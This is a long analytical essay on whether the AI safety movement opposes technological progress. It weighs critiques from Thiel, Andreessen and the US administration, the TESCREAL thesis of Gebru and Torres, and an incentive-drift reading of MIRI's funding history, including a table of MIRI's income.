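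In 2026, members of the US government made this charge. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X in September, after several prominent people in AI had called for slower development. Emil Michael, an under secretary in the department, said that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that President Trump called the danger a hoax, described attempts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy," and described himself as a sufficient guardrail.

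David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations linked to effective altruism. He argues that the regulation they want would handicap the United States against other countries. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that suited it. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the administration's hostility also comes from worry that slower AI development could bring down the stock market.

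An earlier attack on effective altruism arose from a dispute over military uses of AI. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Defense Department, accused Anthropic of hiding behind the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric", in a post that Peacock (2026) reproduces in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*. The company had refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, as it explained in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). Neither refusal would have slowed the development of AI. Thiel counts financial surveillance among the features of the system he fears, so people who attack effective altruism do not all want the same thing.

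### The harm that nobody sees

The critics' best argument is that too much caution causes deaths that nobody notices. Yudkowsky accepted this about medicines in 2008. Because hardly anyone blames regulators for these deaths, even well-meaning officials will be too cautious.

Thiel applies it much more widely. He told Rogan that the FDA had done a good job on thalidomide, but that regulators in general had been better at stopping things than at anything else. He pointed to forty or fifty years without progress on dementia. He argued that computers improved in the same decades because governments regulated the internet lightly, since its effects were mostly confined to the online world. He expects that to change as AI begins to affect the physical world.

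The contrast between software and medicine is suggestive, but regulation is only one difference between them. A programmer can test a change in minutes and copy it at no cost, while a drug trial for a slow disease takes years whatever the rules. Thiel himself told Douthat that dementia might have no cure.

Disasters that caution prevented are also invisible. Thiel told Rogan that if every technology had kept accelerating, with hypersonic weapons and small reactors everywhere, "maybe we wouldn't be sitting here". He thought stagnation had partly protected people even as it deranged their society. Anyone who counts the patients lost to delay also has to count the wars that did not happen, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

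A rough calculation shows what the argument needs in the case of AI. Suppose that faster AI would prevent 1% of the world's 60 million deaths each year. A year's delay would then cost 600,000 lives. That is about 0.0075% of the 8 billion people alive, so the delay would save more lives than it cost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.0075 percentage points. If AI prevented a tenth of all deaths, the figure would be 0.075 points. (Counting future generations would lower the threshold further.)

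The unseen harm of delay is therefore a decisive argument against it only for someone who thinks that the danger from AI is close to zero, that delay would not reduce it, or that the means of enforcing a delay are themselves dangerous. Andreessen holds the first view and Thiel the third. Sacks's warning about foreign competition could support the second, if a less careful country would build the same systems anyway.

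### Three versions of the charge

People who call AI safety anti-progress may mean that its members dislike technology and that AI is only their latest target. They may mean that its proposals would hold technology back, whatever its members feel about it. Or they may mean that its members oppose progress because warnings bring them money, jobs and influence.

Andreessen makes all three claims. He alleges a sixty-year campaign against technology, which is a claim about the field's nature. His remark about murder concerns its effects, and he accuses those he calls bootleggers of acting from self-interest. Sacks's phrase "industrial complex" is mainly a charge of self-interest too. Evidence of the movement's hopes in the 1990s doesn't refute that charge, because people can come to depend on a salary whatever their hopes. Thiel cares most about effects.

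Defenders of the field reply that its founders wanted to build superintelligence. This rebuts the claim that everyone in the field is hostile to technology by nature, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom are clear exceptions. Thiel's memory of the Singularity Institute as "accelerationist" supports the defenders' reply, and he has no reason to flatter the Institute.

A critic can still make the weaker claim that most people who join the field now are wary of technology. The founders' views don't show whether this is true. Some newcomers came from outside transhumanism, and at least one supporter of MIRI's new strategy wanted people to stagnate on purpose.

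The reply also fits effective altruists badly, though they are the government's chosen target. Forlini traces their movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Because the movement did not begin among the Extropians, what the Extropians hoped for in 1995 does not explain why a donor to malaria charities later took up AI.

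Effective altruists' career choices are better evidence of how they view technology. Forlini writes that many went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could greatly benefit humanity as well as destroy it. Some may have gone mainly to restrain their employers, but people who disliked technology in general would be an odd fit for those jobs. Forlini also cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left and their average age was 32, but these figures don't show how they view technology. Asking them about nuclear power, genetically modified crops and new medicines would be a more direct test.

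The founders' hopes are no defence against the charge that the field hinders progress in practice. If governments stopped large training runs tomorrow, hospitals would lose the same future tools however the person who proposed the halt felt about technology.

### The genetic fallacy

Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to judge whether a claim is true by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he found the ring structure of benzene through a daydream about a snake biting its tail. The daydream was not evidence for or against the structure, so chemists had to test the idea.

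Both sides of this dispute are tempted by the fallacy. A defender commits it by arguing that a halt cannot harm progress because a transhumanist thought of it, and an opponent of Thiel by dismissing his argument because it suits his investments. Lichtenberg points out that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles everyone who wants to regulate Thiel, and that Palantir depends on light regulation of surveillance, but adds that the theology may be sincere. The coincidence is a reason to check Thiel's steps more closely, but the fifth step is weak because of what happened with nuclear power, regardless of his investments.

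The field's origins are still fair evidence when the dispute is about what people wanted, as it is when critics say that the field opposes technology by nature.

The movement's origins can also be evidence of its sincerity. Suppose somebody who has always disliked technology would warn about AI nine times out of ten, whether or not he had met a convincing argument, so his warning gives a listener no information about the arguments. Suppose also that somebody who longs for superintelligence would warn against building it half the time if he had met an argument that convinced him, and one time in twenty otherwise. His warning multiplies by ten the odds that he met such an argument. Yudkowsky's change of mind in 2002 was like this second warning, because it went against his hopes and plans.

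This reply has limits. People can be convinced by a wrong argument, as Yudkowsky was by his own arguments for haste in the 1990s. Counting only the converts also makes the warnings look more persuasive than they were, because it leaves out people such as Goertzel and Legg, who had the same hopes and heard the same warnings but went on trying to build AGI.

Treating the founders as reluctant witnesses has a further problem. They warned that AI will become enormously powerful and that its builders will probably fail to control it, but only the second claim went against their hopes. They had believed the first since they were young and had every reason to want it to be true. Thiel doubts the first claim, and told Douthat that he expected AI to be about as important as the internet was in the late 1990s. Yudkowsky's reluctance is no argument against that view, and the capabilities of current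 AI systems are better evidence on the question.

### An exception as large as AI

Safety advocates often answer the charge by pointing to what they support now. Yudkowsky has criticised the slow approval of medicines, and Soares wants research on raising human intelligence. MIRI's treaty drafters say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Some LessWrong readers expressed similar views when they discussed Thiel's interview with Rogan. One wrote that American regulators had effectively banned better reactor designs before civilian research had got far, and hoped that demand for clean power would bring new plants. Another noted that the FDA stopped thalidomide before its standards became much stricter, so that success is little evidence for the stricter standards. A third warned that thorium reactors would spread weapons material to more countries. These few comments are not enough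 to establish what the whole field believes, but their writers were at least judging each technology separately.

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in "The Dial of Progress", a June 2023 reply to Andreessen, that people like Andreessen picture progress as a single dial that society turns up or down, so they see any limit on AI as turning it down for everything. Mowshowitz wants faster progress almost everywhere, for example by making it easier to build houses and power plants, and wants to slow down only the most capable AI.

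Opponents answer that this exception cancels most of the support for progress. If other technologies are stuck, as Thiel believes, then a person who favours progress in everything except AI does not support the progress that is actually happening. He told The Spectator that if there is no other source of growth, "we would be out of our minds not to take it". The exception is larger still if AI becomes the main tool of research, because holding back AI would then also hold back the medicines and reactors it would have helped to design.

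The strength of this argument depends on how powerful AI turns out to be. Thiel estimated in 2025 that the internet had added perhaps one percentage point to yearly growth for ten to fifteen years, and that AI might do about the same, which would leave the economy 10% to 16% larger than it would otherwise have been. That is a large gain, but a halt would not forfeit all of it, since people could go on using existing AI. Thiel also sees other possible sources of growth. In the same Spectator interview, he said that new cures and new kinds of nuclear power would require governments to deregulate the FDA and the nuclear regulator to some extent, and an advocate of a halt could support both reforms.

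The objection is much stronger against people who, like Yudkowsky and Bostrom, think superintelligence could end disease and ageing. A halt would postpone most of the progress they hope for, so they cannot call the exception small. They can answer that a machine powerful enough to do all this could also kill everyone if its builders make a mistake, so greater power increases both the benefits lost by waiting and the danger of hurrying. Andreessen would agree that AI could be this powerful but deny that it would be dangerous, because he thinks a tool has no goals of its own.

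Thiel is less sure. He complained to Rogan that AI's supporters in Silicon Valley were doing a poor job of explaining how it would benefit ordinary people. He dislikes the effective altruists, but said that "this time around they are winning the arguments". He added that if AI were to leave people like horses on their way to the glue factory, "that probably makes me want to become a luddite too".

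## Critics who hold the transhumanist origins against the field

Peter Thiel accuses Yudkowsky and Bostrom of wanting to stop science. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the same two men for nearly the opposite reason, because they think the safety movement still wants superintelligence.

In 2023 Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they treat as a connected set: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope that people will merge with technology and spread through the universe. Rationalists, the community around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, study how to reason better. Torres (2023) noted in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Marc Andreessen adopted the label for a while and included the word "TESCREAList" in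 his Twitter profile.

Torres, who uses the pronoun "they", writes in *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) that they were an active member of these circles from 2009 to 2019. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026), they recall how the futurist Ray Kurzweil drew them in. Kurzweil gave humanity a "better than even chance" of surviving the coming technologies, and Torres at first thought that perhaps nobody should develop these technologies. But Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* persuaded Torres that nobody could stop their development, so Torres embraced it and later worked as Kurzweil's research assistant. Vinge's 1993 essay was also based on the premise that nobody could stop this development, a premise Torres now rejects.

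### The 2024 paper

Gebru and Torres begin their April 2024 article in the journal *First Monday* with an argument about engineering. Engineers can test a system built for a particular job, such as finding tumours in scans, because they know what it should do. AGI has no defined set of uses, so nobody can build it safely, according to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

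Many laboratories treat AGI as an obvious goal. *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces the values behind that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century, according to the abstract on the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute.

Eugenics began as an attempt to improve the human population by influencing who has children. Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves. In the first, governments and scientists relied on selective breeding and compulsory sterilisation, which would take generations to change a population. Supporters of the second wave, in the late twentieth century, looked to genetic engineering and similar technologies, which could change people within one generation. Julian Huxley connects the two, because he was a leading eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism". Gebru and Torres count modern transhumanism as part of the second wave. They think the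 other six movements grew out of it or share its members, and that old prejudices about race, class and disability survive in them.

The evidence for shared members is good. Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians' list, drew up the Singularitarian principles and founded LessWrong. Goertzel, who worked with Yudkowsky's institute, also wrote about cosmism. The evidence about money supports the thesis less well. DAIR lists a cryptocurrency investor's gift of $665 million to the Future of Life Institute as a "TESCREAL donation", but the Future of Life Institute has since called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Jaan Tallinn, who helped to found it, also put money into DeepMind and Anthropic, so a shared funder can pay for organisations that work against each other.

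Gebru and Torres conclude that safety advocates and accelerationists share the same basic goal despite their opposition. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres explains that many effective altruists think society is not ready for superintelligence, while effective accelerationists think it is, but that both want "a sprawling, multigalactic civilization". Torres compares their quarrels to family disputes, which can be vicious among people who agree on nearly everything else.

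The paper ends by urging researchers to give up AGI and build AI for defined tasks. The draft treaty from MIRI's staff would also allow many narrow uses of AI, so people the paper criticises have arrived at a similar policy. The engineering argument for that policy doesn't depend on the historical links between transhumanism and eugenics.

### What the link to eugenics shows

In *Beginning the intelligence age* (The Immanent Frame, 2026), Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion who is also critical of the AI companies, doubts that the line of descent counts against the field in the way Gebru and Torres want. Eugenics was an ordinary application of science in the early twentieth century, not a perversion of it, so she thinks the association is too widespread to be a "simple taint". Statistics, for example, developed alongside eugenics, and doctors still use it to test medicines. If most scientific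 movements of the period had eugenicists among their founders, we learn little about a movement by finding one in its past.

The historical link is also rather weak between Huxley, who supplied the word "transhumanism", and More, who built the philosophy. More's belief in self-direction is hard to reconcile with compulsory sterilisation.

A better argument is based on what people in these movements have believed since then. Grba (2025) points out in *Insidious Imaginaries* that Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk included "dysgenic pressures", the old fear that less intelligent people will have more children. Bostrom did not expect this to matter, because genetic change is much slower than technological change, but he took the idea from that tradition. Yudkowsky and Soares want to raise human intelligence before anyone builds superintelligence, and they too treat intelligence as something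 people should have more of.

Whether this should be called "eugenics" depends largely on whether people choose it for themselves. A government that sterilises people and an adult who takes a drug to think faster both aim at greater ability, but only the government overrides somebody's wishes. Voluntary enhancement could still put pressure on people who refuse it, if employers came to expect it or others began to regard disabled people as mistakes. An opponent can raise these objections to particular uses of the technology without mentioning Huxley.

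### Coxon's resignation and Torres's response

The dispute reached a much larger public in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. The Associated Press reported that Coxon had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI and thought that neither was acting responsibly (Huamani, 2026). He said AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026).

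Within about a day the post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon told the reporter that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of the company. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had given much the same warning before. This time Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed at Anthropic and leads alignment research there, largely agreed, replying, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

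Some critics regard such warnings as a cover for something else. Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, argues that the industry's talk of a rogue AI apocalypse hides reactionary aims. Coxon is a poor example of this, since he gave up money to make his warning. Torres has a different explanation that does not require anyone to be lying. They suspect that people in the TESCREAL movement coordinated to publicise the resignation, but their main argument is about what those people sincerely want. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, sets it out roughly as follows:

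1. Transhumanists hope that people will become a new, posthuman species and fill the universe with digital minds. This requires very powerful technology.
2. The same technology could kill everyone. The obvious answer is to ban it, as Bill Joy proposed in 2000.
3. A permanent ban would also prevent the posthuman future. Bostrom therefore defined existential risk so that never developing the technology counts as a catastrophe too.
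4. Alignment means making sure that superintelligence does not cause an existential catastrophe. An aligned superintelligence is therefore one that brings about the posthuman future.
5. In that future, posthumans replace our species, so the field's aims, "as traditionally conceived", are broadly in favour of human extinction.

The third step is accurate for the founders, since Bostrom and MIRI's leaders have said it would be a tragedy never to build such machines. But Torres's claim that Yudkowsky would find it completely unacceptable never to develop these technologies needs qualifying, because Yudkowsky now wants an indefinite, though not permanent, ban on large training runs.

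The fourth step is weaker because it treats a goal that some researchers have for alignment as part of the word's meaning. An engineer who gets an AI system to follow a hospital's instructions is working on alignment, whatever she thinks about digital minds. Even Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal would have had a superintelligence act on what humanity would want after more thought. If people turned out to want an ordinary human life on Earth, a machine built that way should not have forced a posthuman future on them.

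The last step depends on what counts as extinction. Torres (2026) concedes in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people in these movements reject the idea that AI is humanity's rightful heir. They want posthumans who are "extensions of us", such as people who have merged with machines or copied their minds into computers. Torres still counts this as extinction because our biological species would be gone. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer and activist, told Religion News Service that Yudkowsky is "one of the most profoundly anti-death people" they have ever met. Brennan accepts that Torres may believe a digital copy of Brennan would not be Brennan.

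They disagree partly about whether a copy of a person is still that person. If it is, a species can disappear without anybody dying, but if it isn't, everyone who makes the change dies and leaves a replacement. Another question is what would happen to people who refuse. Vinge's best outcome had room for them, but in 2000 Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence might be worth building even if it were certain to exterminate humanity. Torres's description fits that statement far better than it fits Yudkowsky's present views.

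In November Torres applied the label more widely. In *The Media Is Failing Us* they named Coxon, Soares, Bostrom and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, a former friend of Torres, as people in the movement whom journalists keep giving a platform. A week later Torres discussed a *New York Times* profile of Dario Amodei under the heading "Dario Amodei Is a TESCREAList". According to the profile, in 2007 Amodei was telling a friend about *The Singularity Is Near*, and Kurzweil and Yudkowsky shaped his worldview. Torres is founding an institute to oppose the movement and hopes to influence young progressives in the new Congress.

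The profile shows that Amodei was interested in the Singularity years before he had an AI company. But an interest in Kurzweil's book does not show what a reader wants, as Torres's own history demonstrates. The case against Coxon is weaker. His public reasons were about companies racing each other and putting lives at risk, and someone can accept those reasons without wanting to become posthuman.

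### Grba's critique of existential risk studies

Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on all seven movements. He focuses on what he calls the "techno-utopian complex" of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, wherever and whenever it occurs, and strong longtermism holds that effects on the distant future matter most. He grants that neither effective altruism nor the academic study of existential risk is uniform.

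Grba's most important objection is that Bostrom's definition of existential risk puts a nuclear holocaust in the same category as a future in which people live sustainably and fairly without much new technology. Many people would be content with that future, but they can still worry about extinction, which is a disaster by almost anyone's values.

Grba also argues that talk of extinction helps the largest AI companies, because they can say that only firms with strong internal controls should be licensed to build advanced AI, which would shut out competitors. This is a reasonable suspicion about licensing, but it does not apply to a ban on large training runs, which would stop the licensed firms too.

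Grba doubts that speculation about superintelligence can support any policy, because researchers have no precise definition of intelligence. But governments can write rules without one, such as the limits on computing in MIRI's draft treaty. Grba makes a stronger point when he complains that scholars of existential risk too readily dismissed the option of giving up a technology. That was true of Yudkowsky for many years, but no longer is.

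### Named critics of the label

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL thesis is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. He said academics have not seriously engaged with it because Gebru and Torres consistently use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres answered that the idea is fairly new and that more people are using it. Torres also said that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that people have good reason to be upset about a movement so powerful and often racist.

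In these replies Torres defends the tone but does not address the missing history. That history includes Turing, Wiener and the researchers who developed deep learning, none of whom relied on transhumanism. A full explanation of why companies now pursue AGI would also have to consider that useful AI makes money.

James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, criticize the TESCREAL thesis from the political left. In an essay that Bungacast (2025) lists beside its interview with them, they call the thesis a conspiracy theory and say that it overlooks the progressive wing of each movement in the acronym. "Conspiracy theory" is too strong, since many of the links are public and some of the people involved are proud of them. But Hughes is himself a left-wing transhumanist, so transhumanism does not have to come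 with libertarian politics.

The most detailed reply is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that would surprise an outsider, such as that human minds are not unique and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. They compare this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. Knowing this would help the peasant understand the setting of the parties' arguments, but not how anyone votes.

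Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven views as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI and reject transhumanism. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone is an expected loss of 800 million people who are alive today, which is reason enough to worry without counting digital minds or future generations.

Notes on the *First Monday* paper at Globaia partly answer this criticism with the caveat that not everyone associated with the seven ideologies holds all the views, and that the paper's claim is about the ideas driving the race to build AGI. That claim about cultural influence is defensible, but it doesn't justify calling a particular researcher a TESCREAList, as Torres did with Coxon, without evidence of what he believes.

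Brennan also describes parties in the San Francisco Bay Area where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. Torres can cite this as evidence that the two sides share a social world, while Brennan can cite it as evidence that people in that world disagree about the most important question they face. The disagreement matters more than the shared social world for deciding what governments should do this year. Two people who both hope for superintelligence will take opposite sides on a treaty if one wants to build it now and the other wants to wait decades. MIRI's proposal would outlaw the training runs that AGI companies depend on, so it is hard to see how MIRI is serving the race to build AGI.

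### Two charges that conflict

Thiel and Torres cannot both be right about Yudkowsky if they are talking about what he wants. Torres charges that the leaders of the safety movement want superintelligence, in the sense that they would have it built under some condition that somebody could meet. The anti-progress charge, at its strongest, is that they would refuse it under any condition. Both charges could be false of someone who fears for their life and has never decided what should happen once the danger is over.

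The two charges can both be true if one is about hopes and the other is about effects. Yudkowsky could want a posthuman future and still propose a treaty that holds back medicine for thirty years. But Thiel's phrase "who wants to stop all science" is a claim about what someone wants, and on that question the record supports Torres.

Torres's charge fits Goertzel best, since he is a transhumanist who wrote about cosmism and kept trying to build AGI. It also fits Bostrom, who would regard a permanent ban as a tragedy, and the effective accelerationists, whom the other critics of AI safety count as allies. It describes Yudkowsky and Soares's distant hopes, but not what they are working for now. It does not fit PauseAI's founder or most of the public figures who signed the 2025 statement, unless someone can show that they want posthumans.

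The anti-progress charge is accurate for the supporter of MIRI's new strategy who wanted technology to stagnate. It may fit Torres better than almost anyone Torres criticises. Brennan quotes Torres as calling on humanity "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and reports that they support a possibly permanent moratorium on AI research. Brennan allows that Torres may have put this more strongly than they meant.

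Torres and Yudkowsky would both stop the AI companies now. They would disagree if somebody showed that superintelligence could be built safely, because Yudkowsky would then want to build it.

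## Whether money and careers have moved the field

Yudkowsky's writings suggest that he would want superintelligence built if somebody showed that it was safe. Some critics accept that he began with that hope but doubt that an organisation which lives by warning of a danger would ever agree that the danger had passed. Their claim, incentive drift, is that money, jobs and status have moved the field towards restriction, whatever its founders wanted. It runs roughly like this:

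1. Donors support safety organisations because they fear AI. If the fear faded, the staff would lose income and standing.
2. Staff therefore have a reason to judge the danger large and every remedy incomplete.
3. Nobody has to lie. People who stop believing in the danger tend to leave, and groups that call for stronger measures attract more money, so the field can drift even if all its members are sincere.
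4. Restriction starts as a way of making superintelligence safe and ends up as the aim.

The first two steps are true of almost any campaign, including campaigns against cancer. The third requires donors to pay more for calls for restriction than for other work, and financial records can show whether they do. The fourth, about how a group would behave if the danger fell, is harder to check.

### Goal displacement

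Sociologists call the fourth step goal displacement. Robert Michels described it in *Political Parties* (1911), drawing mainly on the German Social Democrats, his former party. The party had set out to overturn the social order. As it grew, it acquired paid officials, newspapers and property, and its leaders became reluctant to risk these by defying the government. Preserving the organisation, which had been a means to socialism, became a goal in itself.

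David Sills studied a later case in *The Volunteers* (1957). The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the American charity behind the March of Dimes, raised money to fight polio through thousands of local chapters. In 1955 a large trial showed that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked, so the foundation was about to lose its purpose. Sills expected it to find another, because its volunteers and fundraising methods could serve many causes. In 1958 the foundation turned to birth defects and arthritis.

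Michels's study supports the critics less than it may seem to. The party he studied became more moderate as it grew richer, because it had more to lose. Safety organisations that followed the same course would soften their demands to protect their grants and access to officials, but the critics say money has made the field more radical. Sills's foundation fits the critics' argument better, because a group that has lost its programme but kept its staff and savings may take up whatever cause lets it continue.

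### MIRI's income since 2010

MIRI is a good test case because it has changed position several times and has to publish its tax filings. The table gives the totals from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, in millions of dollars, beside the main gifts and changes. "Reserves" are MIRI's assets minus its debts at the end of the year.

| Year | Income | Spending | Reserves | Main gifts and changes |
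|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| 2011 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | |
| 2012 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | Gives up the Singularity Summit in December |
| 2013 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 | Turns from outreach to mathematical research |
| 2014 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | |
| 2015 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.3 | Thiel's support ends |
| 2016 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3.1 | Open Philanthropy gives $500,000 |
| 2017 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 7.6 | New research programme; Open Philanthropy promises $3.75 million |
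| 2018 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 8.9 | |
| 2019 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 8.6 | Open Philanthropy promises $2.1 million |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 | Open Philanthropy promises $7.7 million; MIRI says the new research has largely failed |
| 2021 | 25.6 | 6.8 | 29.6 | Cryptocurrency gifts of $15.6 million and $4.4 million |
| 2022 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 23.8 | |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 19.7 | Adopts the aim of a halt |
| 2024 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 15.2 | Announces the new aim in January |

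MIRI's income peaked in 2021 and was low afterwards partly because MIRI counted all of a $15.6 million donation as income in 2021. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), the money came from an anonymous investor who let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of it per year through 2024, and the rest from 2025.

MIRI's income has followed cryptocurrency prices at least as closely as it has followed MIRI's own positions. Five of the twelve largest donors named in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* made their money in cryptocurrency or built currency systems. MIRI's staff have noticed that such donors give more when prices are high, as they were in 2017 and 2021. Someone who looks only at income could therefore mistake the effect of high cryptocurrency prices for approval of MIRI's work that year.

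### Whether the money came first

**The turn to caution, about 2002.** The Singularity Institute, now MIRI, began accepting donations in April 2001 and received very little for years. In its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), it thanked its "major" contributors for March and April 2004, who had given $7,000 and $1,200. In *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong reader who went through the Institute's early tax filings found that it ended 2004 with about $32,000, and that until 2005 it paid Yudkowsky through research grants that used no public donations.

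Larger sums arrived about three years after the change. Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000 between December 2005 and February 2006, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2007 he and two others together gave $323,000. All of this money went to an organisation that still planned to build a superintelligence, so it can't have been a reward for opposing one.

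A donor did have some influence on the change. Yudkowsky first thought of a fallback morality for his AI out of concern for Brian Atkins, who was funding the Institute. But Yudkowsky remembers this mainly as something he owed a friend of the project, and Atkins had been willing to fund a rush to build AI.

**The turn to research, 2013.** The Institute gave up the Singularity Summit, which was slightly profitable according to GiveWell's interview notes (2011). Its programme income fell from $295,000 in 2012 to $1,200 in 2013. Its total income rose slightly that year, then fell by about a third in 2014.

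A sceptic could still see the change as a bid for respectable donors. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) mentions that readers had been asking about the Institute for years, and Karnofsky refused to recommend it in 2012. Muehlhauser, who led the change, was good at repairing relations with donors. In 2015 he left for Open Philanthropy, a large funder that had grown out of GiveWell. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research it had reviewed.

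Even if this suspicion is right, the incentive was the opposite of the one the critics describe, because a cautious funder preferred mathematical research to public warnings.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy promised MIRI $3.75 million over three years, after receiving a very positive outside review of a MIRI paper on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Open Philanthropy wanted to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and MIRI expected to spend the money mostly on salaries for researchers, engineers and support staff. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI, $7.7 million over two years, in February 2020. Ten months later Soares wrote that MIRI's main research programme had largely failed.

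An organisation that tailors its message to its funders would not have written this. The funder had already promised the grant, so the admission risked only later grants, but those were worth millions. It did not deter other donors. MIRI received the two cryptocurrency gifts five months later, and described the smaller one, from Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, as a contribution to its research programme.

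MIRI began calling for a halt to AI development in 2023, when it needed donors less than ever. It started the year with $23.8 million, enough for more than four years at its 2022 rate of spending, and was not running fundraisers. It received $17.7 million in contributions in 2018–2020 and $3.4 million in 2022–2024.

The missing fundraisers explain only part of this fall of over $14 million, since MIRI's campaigns in 2017, 2018 and 2019 raised about $4 million altogether. Most of the rest came from a decline in large grants. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy as of April 2026. The four grants in the table account for $14.1 million of that, so at most $1.9 million can have come after them.

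MIRI paid for its first years of campaigning for a halt largely with money it had saved during its years of technical research. It had planned to raise money in 2024 but found that it still had just over two years of reserves (MIRI 2024). When it held its first fundraiser in six years, it wrote that it did not know how many past funders would support the new work (MIRI 2025).

MIRI's doubts were partly justified. It asked for $6 million by the end of December 2025 and got $3.4 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. About 350 people gave. The 195 new donors supplied 38% of the money, so most of it came from previous supporters. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor added $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that these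 gifts and the fundraiser roughly tripled its reserves.

In each of the four cases, MIRI changed its position without first receiving a large gift for the new one. The gifts of 2026 cannot have caused a change that MIRI made in 2023, but they give it a reason not to change back, and that reason will be stronger if it hires staff skilled in campaigning. The drift claim does not explain well how MIRI reached its present view, but it could still explain why MIRI keeps that view if the evidence shifts against it.

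### MIRI and the polio foundation

Sills's version of the claim fits the timing better, because it doesn't depend on a donor having paid for the new position in advance. At the end of 2021 MIRI had $29.6 million, a research staff, and a main programme that its leaders had given up on. It could have closed and passed the money to others, but it cut its spending by about a fifth in 2022 and then found a new programme.

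But the halt MIRI calls for is meant to serve its earlier purpose, whereas the polio foundation's second cause did nothing about polio. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), for 2024, repeats the mission statement MIRI has used since 2013, which still allows for building a smarter-than-human intelligence. Charities often copy such wording from year to year, so it is only weak evidence of what MIRI's leaders want.

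MIRI's work has changed almost completely. In 2024 it spent $5.0 million on its programmes, which it described as public communication and technical research in the service of AI governance. For 2026 it expected to spend about $3.2 million on outreach, $2.3 million on research (largely on governance) and $2.6 million on running the organisation. It still supports a small amount of alignment research. If somebody found a promising new approach to alignment, MIRI would have few people to work on it, and many of its staff would have jobs that depend on a halt still being necessary.

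### The rest of the field

The Future of Life Institute is a harder case for defenders of the field, because there the money did come first. In 2021, two years before its pause letter, it received about $665 million from Buterin, roughly ten times MIRI's total income from 2010 to 2024. The gift came too late to explain why Tegmark and Tallinn feared AI, but it paid for an organisation large enough to campaign on that fear for years without pressure from other donors in either direction.

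The field has grown quickly, and its growth gives the drift claim some support. Stephen McAleese, who counts the field's organisations and their staff, estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, 300 of them on technical research, and about 1,100 in 2025, 600 of them on technical research. The share doing other work rose from a quarter to nearly half.

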